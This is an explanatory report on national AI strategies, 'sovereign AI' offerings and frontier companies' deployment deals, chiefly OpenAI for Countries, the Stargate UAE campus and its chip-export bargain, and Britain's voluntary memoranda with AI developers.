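# National and Regional AI Strategies and the Deployment Plans of Frontier AI Companies

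## What national AI strategies and company deployment plans are, and where they meet

A national AI strategy is a government's published statement of what it wants from artificial intelligence (AI) on its territory and the money, laws and purchasing it intends to use to get it. A deployment plan is a company's decisions about where, when, to whom and on what terms to offer its AI models, and where to run them. The two meet because the strongest general-purpose models come from a handful of private companies, the frontier developers or "labs", nearly all of them American or Chinese. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about ninety per cent. Most governments that write an AI strategy are therefore planning around models that foreign companies make and can decline to supply.

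### What a strategy contains

AI policy was once mostly regulation. *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes how governments now also invest in infrastructure, data, talent and models. A strategy usually starts with non-binding goals, followed by funding through grants, subsidised chips or public stakes in companies. Planning rules determine how long a data centre waits for land and a grid connection, which may matter more to its builder than a grant. Governments also buy AI themselves and regulate the conditions under which anyone may sell it.

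In the European Union, 24 of the 27 member states have adopted a national AI strategy, according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*. Only a minority publish evaluations or track progress against measurable indicators, as the OECD's *Tracking Europe's progress on AI* notes. Anyone who wants to know whether a strategy worked therefore mostly has to look at contracts and buildings. The OECD also finds that member governments are less prepared to buy AI for the public sector than to fund it.

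"AI capability" covers at least four goals, though politicians tend to speak of it as one thing. A country can reach one of these goals without getting closer to the others.

A government may want to host compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. Kenya, for instance, offers geothermal power to foreign partners. Hosting brings construction work and perhaps faster local service, but it does not let the government choose which models run there.

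Some governments want a model developer of their own. South Korea picked five research teams to build national models and gave them funding, compute and data-centre support. In Nigeria, the company Awarri worked with the government on a model for African languages. Both examples come from *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford HAI brief on what companies sell to governments as AI sovereignty. Few such projects aim to build frontier models, for which a single training run may cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

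A country can seek access to the best models through contracts and diplomacy, without building anything. Iceland, for example, traded high-quality language data for its partnership with OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT.

Lastly, there is AI adoption in schools, ministries and firms. The Tony Blair Institute, whose work Woodward and Rogoyski cite, thinks states will fall behind mainly by failing to use existing AI, and much less by failing to build their own.

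These goals can also conflict. If a government buys a foreign chatbot for its whole civil service, use spreads quickly, but its domestic developer loses the customer it most needed. A government that shuts out foreign models to protect that developer loses access to them. Few places attempt the full range. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, could name only a handful with working programmes in compute, models and data together, among them India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan (CNAS, 2026).

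### What a developer decides

A developer with a finished model has to choose which countries to serve and when to launch in each. It may stage the release, giving selected users the model weeks or months before everyone else. It sets a price and decides where to host the model for inference (running it to answer requests) and whether a customer's data stays in the customer's country. It also decides how much to adapt the product to a local language, a school curriculum or a public service. OpenAI offers governments this kind of adaptation but keeps the model closed, so a partner country cannot retrain it independently.

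Revenue gives a developer a reason to serve every market. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the American labs earn a growing amount from users abroad, which makes withdrawing from those markets expensive. But the labs also spend far more than they earn, so a foreign data centre competes for money with everything else they want to build. A one-gigawatt site costs close to forty billion dollars. Chips are scarce, and those serving one market are unavailable to another. Power prices also influence where the chips go, and European industry pays roughly double the American price for electricity.

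Legal and security concerns, by contrast, tend to delay releases. When a new rule is unclear, a company may hold back a release until its lawyers know what the rule requires. It may also give a model that is good at finding software flaws to a few trusted defenders first. The company's home government can override its commercial plan with an export control, which requires a licence before a product, technology or service goes to foreign persons. The United States did this in an order in June 2026, after which the developer Anthropic switched off two models for all users.

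### Who can switch off what

Suppose a ministry answers citizens' letters with an assistant built on a foreign company's closed model, which runs in a data centre near the minister's office. The service depends on six layers of supply, and different parties can interrupt each of them, even though the minister may well describe the arrangement as national control.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | What they can do to the ministry |
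|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The utility and grid operator, under national law | Cut or ration power |
| Chips | Nvidia as designer, TSMC of Taiwan as manufacturer, the US government through export licences | Refuse replacements and extra capacity; chips already in place keep running |
| Data centre | The owner, and the offtaker, the customer that commits to rent the capacity | Close the site or give up the lease; without an offtaker the owner may never finance the building |
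| Cloud service | An American cloud company, or a local firm running its software | Suspend the account or stop updates |
| Model | The developer and its home government | Withdraw the model |
| Application | The ministry and its software contractor | Turn the assistant off, or move it to another model if they prepared for that |

Location helps the ministry with the top of this table and much less with the rest. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that American controls on Nvidia's chips long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A local building gives almost no protection at the model layer. When Anthropic's models became unavailable in June 2026, businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that this happened because the duty to comply lay with the model's supplier, and neither the platforms nor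 their customers could do anything about it.

Companies have put the most effort into reassuring governments about the cloud layer. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the offers of Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) by who operates the service. In the lightest version, the American company still owns and runs everything but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it cannot read their stored data. Microsoft and AWS have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably interpret that promise as an admission that American jurisdiction still applies to them.

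In a stronger version, a local company operates the cloud. In France, S3NS, majority-owned by the defence group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French telecoms and IT firms, uses Microsoft's. The aim is to put the data under French and European law and out of reach of American requests. Staff living in the EU operate AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, but AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, so the legal protection is narrower. Defence and intelligence customers can use disconnected clouds, which security-cleared local staff run with no link to the supplier's global network. Many of these clouds are classified, so it is hard to establish how disconnected they are.

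A closed model that a ministry reaches through any of these cloud arrangements still belongs to its developer. If the ministry instead uses an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer has published, it has the weights on its own machines and nobody abroad can take them back. It still needs chips, though, and may never get the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the US government has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, which are among the most capable available. They therefore advise governments to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the capacity to run them, rather than count on downloading them later.

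### How the two sides deal with each other

The most visible channel is the memorandum of understanding, a written statement of shared intentions that gives both parties something to announce but usually has no legal force. A contract is binding, at least on price and service. A joint venture such as Bleu goes further by giving local firms ownership of the operating company.

Developers also try to influence the rules, by filing written responses when a government consults on a draft law and by lobbying officials and legislators in private. Their interests often diverge. In July 2026, as Washington weighed a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a public letter in favour of open weights. James (2026) observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did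 not sign. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case to policymakers that same week. A government that consults "the industry" may therefore be hearing from the companies that stand to gain.

Codes of practice and voluntary accords fall between lobbying and law. Companies accept written commitments, sometimes in the hope of avoiding stricter ones. Several technology executives signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with President Trump in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data centers 'superintelligence factories'* (2026). Ministers and chief executives also make announcements at summits, and the host is not always a government. Nvidia advertised a "Sovereign AI Summit" at its trade conference in March 2025, with ministers, policymakers and AI leaders from more than ten nations on the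 programme.

A company's home government can also help sell its products. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration plans to name more than two dozen companies "national champions" to help them sell abroad. OpenAI already coordinates with the US government on its programme of deals with foreign governments. A ministry negotiating with an American lab may therefore be negotiating indirectly with the US government.

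### "Sovereign AI"

Much of this business is now called sovereign AI, a loose term for national control over some part of AI. Governments had claimed sovereignty over data and digital infrastructure for more than a decade before the word was applied to AI models. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did most to spread the newer phrase. In November 2023 he told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". He repeated the message in Dubai in February 2024, saying of national AI infrastructure, "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024). According to Nvidia's own account of the talk, Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, Huang assured the Emirati AI minister that building such infrastructure is neither very costly nor very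 hard.

Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?* set out Nvidia's definition of the term at the time, which was a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. The infrastructure in Lee's examples, from France to Singapore, is largely Nvidia hardware. Nvidia had a strategic reason for the campaign as well as an immediate one. Its largest customers, the American cloud companies, are designing their own chips, and selling to governments and national telecoms operators is a way to depend less on those companies. Nvidia sells these buyers "AI factories", ready-designed data centres packaged with networking and software. Meinhardt and colleagues found such projects in 25 countries by June 2026 and cite reports that sovereign AI brings Nvidia roughly $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue.

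The phrase caught on, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls AI sovereignty "a central organizing principle" of recent government action. Nvidia has since dropped the word "sovereign" in places. On its site, the post about the Dubai talk is now titled "Every Country Needs AI", and the text reads "AI adapted for each country" where Huang once described sovereign AI. In July 2026 Nvidia published *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, which reuses much of Lee's explainer without the word. *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) covered the July publication as a new framework. The reason for the change is unclear, and an Nvidia white paper still offers advice on "sovereign large language models".

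Part of the confusion comes from sellers, each of which defines sovereignty as what it sells. Nvidia defines it as owning the machines and training models on them. OpenAI defines it as local access to a model that remains OpenAI's, and the cloud companies define it as control over operations and data. Smaller national firms mostly mean that the service runs in the country under its laws, even if its parts come from abroad. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, depends on Nvidia's chips.

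Governments differ among themselves too. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, separate data localisation, a rule that data must stay in the country, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology that stores and processes it. A foreign company can satisfy the first and still manage the data. The two researchers, who work at the consultancy Accenture, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and write it as a weighted sum:

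$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

Here D, C, M and N stand for a country's capacity in data, compute, models and norms (local languages, values and priorities), each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. Control over models, M, rises with spending on models and with the product of D and C, so a country with plenty of chips but little usable data gains little from combining them. Each government chooses its own weights, so two governments with identical data centres and models can disagree about how sovereign they are without either being wrong.

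Critics use the term "sovereignty washing" for offers that promise independence but deepen reliance on the seller. Meinhardt and colleagues credit the American companies with some gains, such as keeping public records in the country and giving local developers their first access to advanced chips, but conclude that the offers more often change the form of a country's dependence than remove it. A country that moves from an American cloud to an Nvidia AI factory still depends on an American supplier, and leaving Nvidia later would mean rewriting a good deal of code.

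The brief is better evidence of what companies promise than of how the systems perform. It draws on public announcements and counts only projects that fit the companies' own labels, so it omits any Nvidia cluster that nobody called an "AI factory". Stanford HAI has also received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the brief's four authors consults for Google. The main finding is not favorable to those donors. The advice that governments should accept some dependence on American providers is more favorable to them, though Woodward and Rogoyski, writing from Britain, reach much the same view.

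Since the label covers so many arrangements, a reader faced with any deal between a government and a developer learns more by asking:

1. What did the government want: compute on its soil, a developer of its own, access to the best models, or wider use?
2. What did the company plan to do, and what did it expect to gain?
3. Which of the promises could either side enforce?
4. What did they actually build, buy or switch on?
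5. Who could withdraw, and what would the other side have left?

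## OpenAI for Countries and the Stargate UAE data centre

OpenAI sells to governments through OpenAI for Countries, a programme it launched on 7 May 2025. The programme grew out of Stargate, the company's plan to build AI data centres in the United States. OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion private investment vehicle with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Emirati money was therefore part of the American plan before any foreign government had its own Stargate. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) then became the first partner in OpenAI for Countries.

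### The terms of May 2025

OpenAI (2025) presented the programme as an answer to governments that had asked for help in building "their own Stargates". With each partner it proposed to:

- help build data centres inside the country, so that data could stay there and local organisations could adapt AI to it in private;
- supply citizens with a version of ChatGPT fitted to their language and culture, for use in health care, schools and public services;
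- keep strengthening the security controls on its models, including the physical protection of the data centres that run them;
- raise a national start-up fund from local money and its own.

Partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, which OpenAI described as investing in "continued US-led AI leadership". It would coordinate with the US government throughout. OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects with individual countries or regions.

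The investment clause sets the offer apart from an ordinary sale, because a government that buys a cloud service does not usually also help finance the seller's buildings in the seller's home country. The published terms did not include a price, a guarantee that a partner would get the newest model, or a notice period if OpenAI wanted to withdraw. Individual contracts may cover these points.

OpenAI said it involved the US government because working closely with it was the best way to spread "democratic AI". By this it meant, among other things, that people can choose how they work with AI, that governments do not use AI to amass control, and that companies compete in a free market. OpenAI also needed the government's consent to build in the Gulf, because exports of advanced chips to the region require American licences.

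### Schools, skills and start-ups

In January 2026, at an event alongside the World Economic Forum, OpenAI expanded what it offers through OpenAI for Countries. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) lists new work on education, health, AI skills and certificates, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-up accelerators. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, heads OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI can supply all of these without building data centres, which matters because its Stargate sites in Britain and Norway did not go ahead as announced.

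Education for Countries is the most developed of the additions. OpenAI (2026) described it as combining ChatGPT Edu (the version of the chatbot for schools and universities), teacher training, certificates and joint research on whether students learn more. The first participants were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the UAE and Italy's conference of university rectors. OpenAI starts with teachers and also gives university students access, but secondary-school pupils take part only in small pilots at first.

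By May 2026, Singapore had joined, and OpenAI (2026) had reported figures for some of the participating countries. In Estonia, ChatGPT Edu reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. In Jordan, over a million students had used an AI assistant called Siraj, part of a wider government initiative. Slovak university staff reported in an early survey that they saved around five hours a week. Kazakhstan had trained more than 84,000 educators, and the 44,000 active users among them sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or roughly one a day each. OpenAI gave no figures for the UAE.

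These figures measure reach and some self-reported time savings. Evidence on learning will have to come from OpenAI's ongoing study with the University of Tartu and Stanford, which follows more than 20,000 Estonian students. OpenAI has promised to publish the findings.

A country's partnership with OpenAI can now involve little commitment. In November 2026, Chile's science minister signed a memorandum of understanding with the company on training civil servants and helping start-ups. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement is non-binding and commits nobody to an investment. The US government is still involved. OpenAI credits the support of a US Commerce Department programme for exporting American AI, in which the company is an "anchor partner".

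### The capability overhang

Osborne's case for these efforts rests on what OpenAI calls a "capability overhang", by which he means the gap between those who already take advantage of AI tools and everyone else. When OpenAI launched Education for Countries, it used the phrase for the gap between what the tools can do and how people use them.

The argument is that governments should bring AI into schools, workplaces and public services now, whether or not they can build their own. The evidence is that a typical "power user" uses about seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as a typical user, by giving them longer, multi-step jobs, and that among the more than 70 countries where people use ChatGPT most, some use three times as much per person as others. Income alone does not explain the difference between countries, since Vietnam and Pakistan rank among the top users of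 agentic tools, which carry out several steps of a task on their own. If deeper use makes people more productive, the countries that have it will pull ahead, and the rest may find it hard to catch up.

Osborne writes that the differences already translate into real gains, but his figures describe how people use ChatGPT, not what they produce with it. Heavy use might make a country's workers more productive, or workers who were already productive might use ChatGPT more. The figures also cover only one company's product, so a country whose firms had switched to Chinese open-weight models would appear to be falling behind.

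Even without the statistics, a government may want civil servants and teachers to get more out of software they already have. This also suits OpenAI if it charges by usage. A customer who moves from short questions to long tasks uses more computing, which brings in revenue under metered pricing but not under a flat subscription. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, an announcement of September 2026, applies metered pricing to the American public sector. OpenAI dropped the licence fee for government users, normally $15 a month each, and halved the price of usage. An agency can now give every employee a free account, and its bill grows as they learn to use it.

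OpenAI and a minister for public-service reform can both want wider use of AI, for different reasons, but their interests differ on the choice of supplier. The overhang argument, if right, supports wider use of any capable model, including a rival's or an open-weight model that the government runs itself. It gives a ministry no reason to choose OpenAI, and training a whole teaching profession on one company's product makes a later switch more expensive.

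### What a government may change in ChatGPT

A ministry that gives every pupil the same chatbot will want it to follow the national curriculum, and some governments will want it adapted further. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out the company's rules for local versions. The only pilot it names is a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods.

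In every deployment, OpenAI prohibits the use of its models for mass surveillance, persecution or violence, for manipulating people at scale, or for undermining their participation in civic life. Further rules cover products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Local versions of these products may change language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires something to be left out, OpenAI must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI must also mark anything added.

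Under these rules, a government can remove content as long as the user sees that something is missing, but it cannot replace that content with its own account of events presented as ChatGPT's.

Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a ChatGPT fluent in the local Arabic dialect, possibly with content restrictions. One person who worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The global ChatGPT would remain available alongside it, with changes where Emirati law prohibits certain content. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* adds that OpenAI was fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on a limited set of examples) because retraining would cost more.

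A pro-government slant in the ordinary consumer product would break OpenAI's rule on the balance of facts. That rule may not apply if G42 supplies the special version to ministries, because OpenAI listed it among its commitments for products it offers directly to consumers. The ban on manipulation would still apply, but people can disagree about whether a loyal tone is manipulation. Whether or not it broke a rule, a chatbot that defended a hereditary monarchy would be hard to square with OpenAI's promotion of democratic AI.

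### The partners in Stargate UAE

The UAE was working on AI long before OpenAI arrived. It adopted a national AI strategy and appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and founded an AI university in 2019, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The strategy is mostly about using AI in education, health care, transport and energy. More recently, the country has also wanted to host computing for the whole region and earn money from it as it moves its economy away from oil.

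The UAE pursues its AI strategy mainly through G42, an AI group controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. He is the president's brother and the national security adviser, and he runs the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. G42 had already changed course once to satisfy the US government. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, a partnership that depended largely on G42's promise to end its ties with the Chinese technology company Huawei.

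On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a "UAE-US AI Campus" that would cover 26 square kilometres and draw up to five gigawatts (GW) of electricity. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. A week later OpenAI announced that it would take part, with a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE inside the campus. The first 200 megawatts (MW) would go live in 2026.

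According to the trade publication Converge Digest, G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it together, Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, Cisco provides the networking and network security, and SoftBank backs the project. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is the developer. Reuters puts the cost of the full gigawatt at $30 billion.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* paired the cluster with Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites, the same exchange OpenAI had proposed to all governments two weeks earlier. The company also promised to help the UAE use AI in government, energy, health care, education and transport. It said the UAE would become the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide", but did not explain what that would add for people who could already open an account.

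The campus is far larger than the UAE itself needs. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of it, and the Commerce Department described it as a base from which American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, could serve those people with little network delay. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the campus at full size could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

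### Chips in exchange for investment

The campus needs Nvidia's chips, and the United States has restricted their sale to the Gulf since 2023 for fear that they would end up serving China. Someone could smuggle the chips out, or a Chinese customer could rent them remotely. Guards and inventories help against smuggling. The operator has to know who its customers are to keep Chinese users from renting the chips, so the US and UAE governments agreed to tighten identity checks and to reserve the campus's computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

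*Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg report published by NDTV in October, describes the rest of the bargain. Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. For every dollar's worth of chips it received, the UAE would invest a dollar in the United States. That investment is part of the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years, which it has not broken down by project.

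A pledge of that size would be difficult to enforce all at once, but linking it to licences makes it easier to enforce in stages. Washington issued the first licences under the May agreement only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount, and it can set the same condition for each later batch. The UAE can withhold investment if the licences stop coming, but by then its data centre may be half empty. Some Emirati officials had already grown frustrated at the pace.

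American companies got their chips first. The licences that Bloomberg reported covered several billion dollars' worth of chips for companies such as Oracle to use in the UAE, and none for G42. Microsoft had received separate approval in September to ship more than 60,000 chips for its own operations there, under safeguards it called "stringent", according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). In November, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of the yearly share it was due under the May plan.

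The approval came with security and reporting requirements, and the department promised to monitor compliance continuously. It did not publish the requirements and was still discussing them with the company at the time. Emirati descriptions give some idea of them. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington refers to a "Regulated Technology Environment", which requires Emirati organisations that want American chips to follow rules on physical and computer security, admit auditors and outside assessors, and accept oversight by both governments. G42 (2025) says that it designed this system and that the system is approved under the Commerce Department's guidelines. G42 also promised to match in the United States whatever it builds in the UAE.

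The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for the technology, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Commerce Department's public announcement of the campus had mentioned preventing diversion but did not name China, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise covers only Huawei equipment or also Chinese models and research partners.

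### What stood in Abu Dhabi by December 2026

Construction went fairly fast. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported in October 2025 that G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt in three years. Two months later, builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete for the first 200 MW, which was due for completion in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By June 2026, the site was forecast to be operating before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*.

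Khazna announced on 8 December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the facility was only then entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and equipment before customers move in. The campus had therefore not begun regular service, and OpenAI had three weeks left to meet its promise of 200 MW live in 2026. Workers and machinery were arriving for the next phase. The first 200 MW is a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and 4 per cent of the whole campus's.

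A delay of a few months is small for a project of this size, especially given that a war broke out in the region. The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and six months later Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal.

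Iran was deliberately targeting American technology companies. In March, its Revolutionary Guards declared that the regional operations of 18 of them, including Stargate UAE's partners Oracle and Cisco, were legitimate targets, according to the Chinese news report *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (凤凰网, 2026). In April, the Iranian armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE itself and showing a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked.

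Public statements remained confident, with a speaker at a June forum assuring the audience that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). In private, officials were reworking the project, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in September and based on six people who knew of the discussions. Four of them expected the single campus to become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would stay where it was, with added protection. For the rest of the project, officials were considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for military data, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors and jamming equipment.

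Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision or what the changes would cost. G42 replied that work was going as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. Dispersing the computing should make it harder to destroy, but would also require more fences and backup power and give American inspectors more sites to visit.

### Who owns it and who can stop it

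OpenAI called the programme a way to build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". Sovereignty and coordination with the U.S. government are in tension, so it helps to examine the parts of the service separately.

| Part | Who owns or runs it | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Site and buildings | Khazna, G42's data-centre company | The Emirati authorities, and Iran by force |
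| Electricity | Emirati suppliers, from nuclear, solar and gas plants | The Emirati authorities |
| Chips | American operators such as Oracle, and G42 for its licensed share | Washington, by refusing licences for more; the Emirati authorities, by closing the site |
| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Either company, or Washington by an order to them |
| Models | OpenAI | OpenAI, or Washington by an order to it |

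Ownership of the chips is the least certain detail. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, according to NDTV. But G42 said it was building the cluster "for OpenAI" and that its own chip approval would speed the work. The partners have not disclosed whose chips will fill the first two buildings.

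Chip ownership makes only a limited difference to a ministry in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI could withdraw its model even if G42 owned every chip in the data centre, as Anthropic withdrew two of its models after the US order of June 2026. G42 could then run an open-weight model on its own chips, which it could not do on chips owned by Oracle, but only if it had a model ready and the licence conditions allowed it.

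The UAE has some leverage of its own, because it controls the land and the electricity, and several American companies now have a great deal of equipment and planned revenue there. Closing the site would hurt OpenAI and Oracle, and the US government would have to consider those losses before cutting off the UAE. This leverage is useful in a negotiation but much less useful once the UAE has lost access to a model, because closing the site would also leave it without the service it wanted and probably without any more chips.

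Although the UAE hosts the campus, the agreement reserves its computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models, but they would connect as customers. UAE Preferred, a promotional website, describes the site as dedicated to "secure, sovereign and scalable compute to US companies". "Sovereign" is an odd word for computing dedicated to foreign companies, though it may be fair if it means that data stays in the country. The UAE gets a large site and a share of the chips, but no control over OpenAI's models.

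### The argument over the deal

American supporters of the agreement say that the Gulf will buy AI from someone and that the United States should be the seller. Sacks argued that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", while Biden's limits on chip sales had pushed these countries towards China. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute, calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and expects the security standards in these first approvals to draw other emerging markets towards American technology. OpenAI adds that the arrangement gives an ally secure access to advanced AI and brings Emirati money into American data centres.

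The UAE's own case is mainly about trust. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba points out that the country already operates some of America's most sophisticated weapons and runs a civilian nuclear programme with American cooperation under strict safeguards. After G42's approval in November, Al Otaiba (2025) also stressed Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip-making in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*. The comparison with weapons is reasonable for the risk of theft, but it fits remote use less well, because foreign customers can use a chip remotely in a way they can't use a fighter jet.

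Critics inside the Trump administration and in Congress doubted that so large a site should be outside the United States, especially in a country with close business ties to Beijing. Before Trump's trip, the plan had been to allow about 100,000 chips a year. The figure then rose to as many as 500,000, and some officials thought the United States had got too little in return, particularly on China. They also believed that the May agreement lacked sufficiently detailed security conditions. The later audits and reporting rules partly address that complaint, but outsiders cannot judge how much because the requirements are unpublished. Since the war, another objection has been that Iranian missiles can reach the site.

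Much of the disagreement is about what the UAE would have done without the deal. In 2025 Huawei offered customers there a few thousand older-model chips and remote access to better systems in China, but it had won little business by July. Sacks and others took the offer as a reason to move faster, before Huawei had more to sell. Other officials thought it showed that Huawei could not supply the Gulf in large volumes. If they were right, the UAE had no other source of computing on this scale, and Washington could have asked for stricter terms and still got the deal.

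## Britain and Norway: two OpenAI data centres that did not go ahead as announced

In 2025 OpenAI announced two Stargate projects in Europe, one in Norway in July and one in Britain in September, both smaller than Stargate UAE. It paused the British project within seven months of announcing it, and it never signed up as the direct customer of the Norwegian one. By contrast, G42 finished the first buildings of Stargate UAE about a year and a half after OpenAI announced that project.

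### What Britain wanted

Britain's strategy is the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and unpaid government adviser, wrote it, and Keir Starmer's Labour government accepted all its recommendations in January 2025. The plan covers skills, research and public services, but its goals for compute led the government to OpenAI and to Nscale, a young British company that builds data centres and rents out AI chips.

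Clifford distinguished sovereign compute, which the public sector owns or allocates, from domestic compute, which private companies own and run in Britain. A minister can assign sovereign compute to a cancer researcher or an intelligence agency. Domestic compute brings investment and may serve British customers, but its owners decide who gets it. The UK government promised in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* to expand sovereign compute at least twentyfold by 2030.

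A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an infographic on progress, put AI compute capacity at 21 exaFLOPs, up from 2 the year before. (One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second.) Most of the increase came from the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. The target for 2030 is 420 exaFLOPs, twenty times the 2025 level. According to the accompanying report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* one year on, the government has committed £2 billion to the expansion.

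The UK depends on private investors for domestic compute, and the government's main way of attracting them is the AI Growth Zone, an area where it tries to remove obstacles to building data centres. *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, a government policy paper of November 2025, sets out faster planning, help with grid connections, some support with energy prices, and a rule that lets local councils keep more of the business taxes. By January 2026 there were five zones, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, Lanarkshire and the North East of England.

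### What the memoranda commit anyone to

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda of understanding with three frontier developers in 2025. It published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December.

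| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore tools that help people find government information and services online | Look for uses across government, perhaps including justice, defence and education technology | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer; seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum |
| Science and security | Continue research with the UK AI Security Institute; explore scientific uses | Perhaps start a new programme for sharing technical information | Priority access to scientific models for British researchers, and to frontier models for the AI Security Institute |
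| Infrastructure | Explore how to secure the supply chain for advanced AI | Identify ways to deliver the Action Plan's priorities, perhaps by joining AI Growth Zones | Support the launch of automated laboratories |
| Legal force | None | None | None; runs for 36 months |

All three are voluntary and leave the government free to buy from anyone. Google's memorandum is the most explicit about its limits, stating that it creates no financial commitments and no obligation to pursue any particular commercial agreement.

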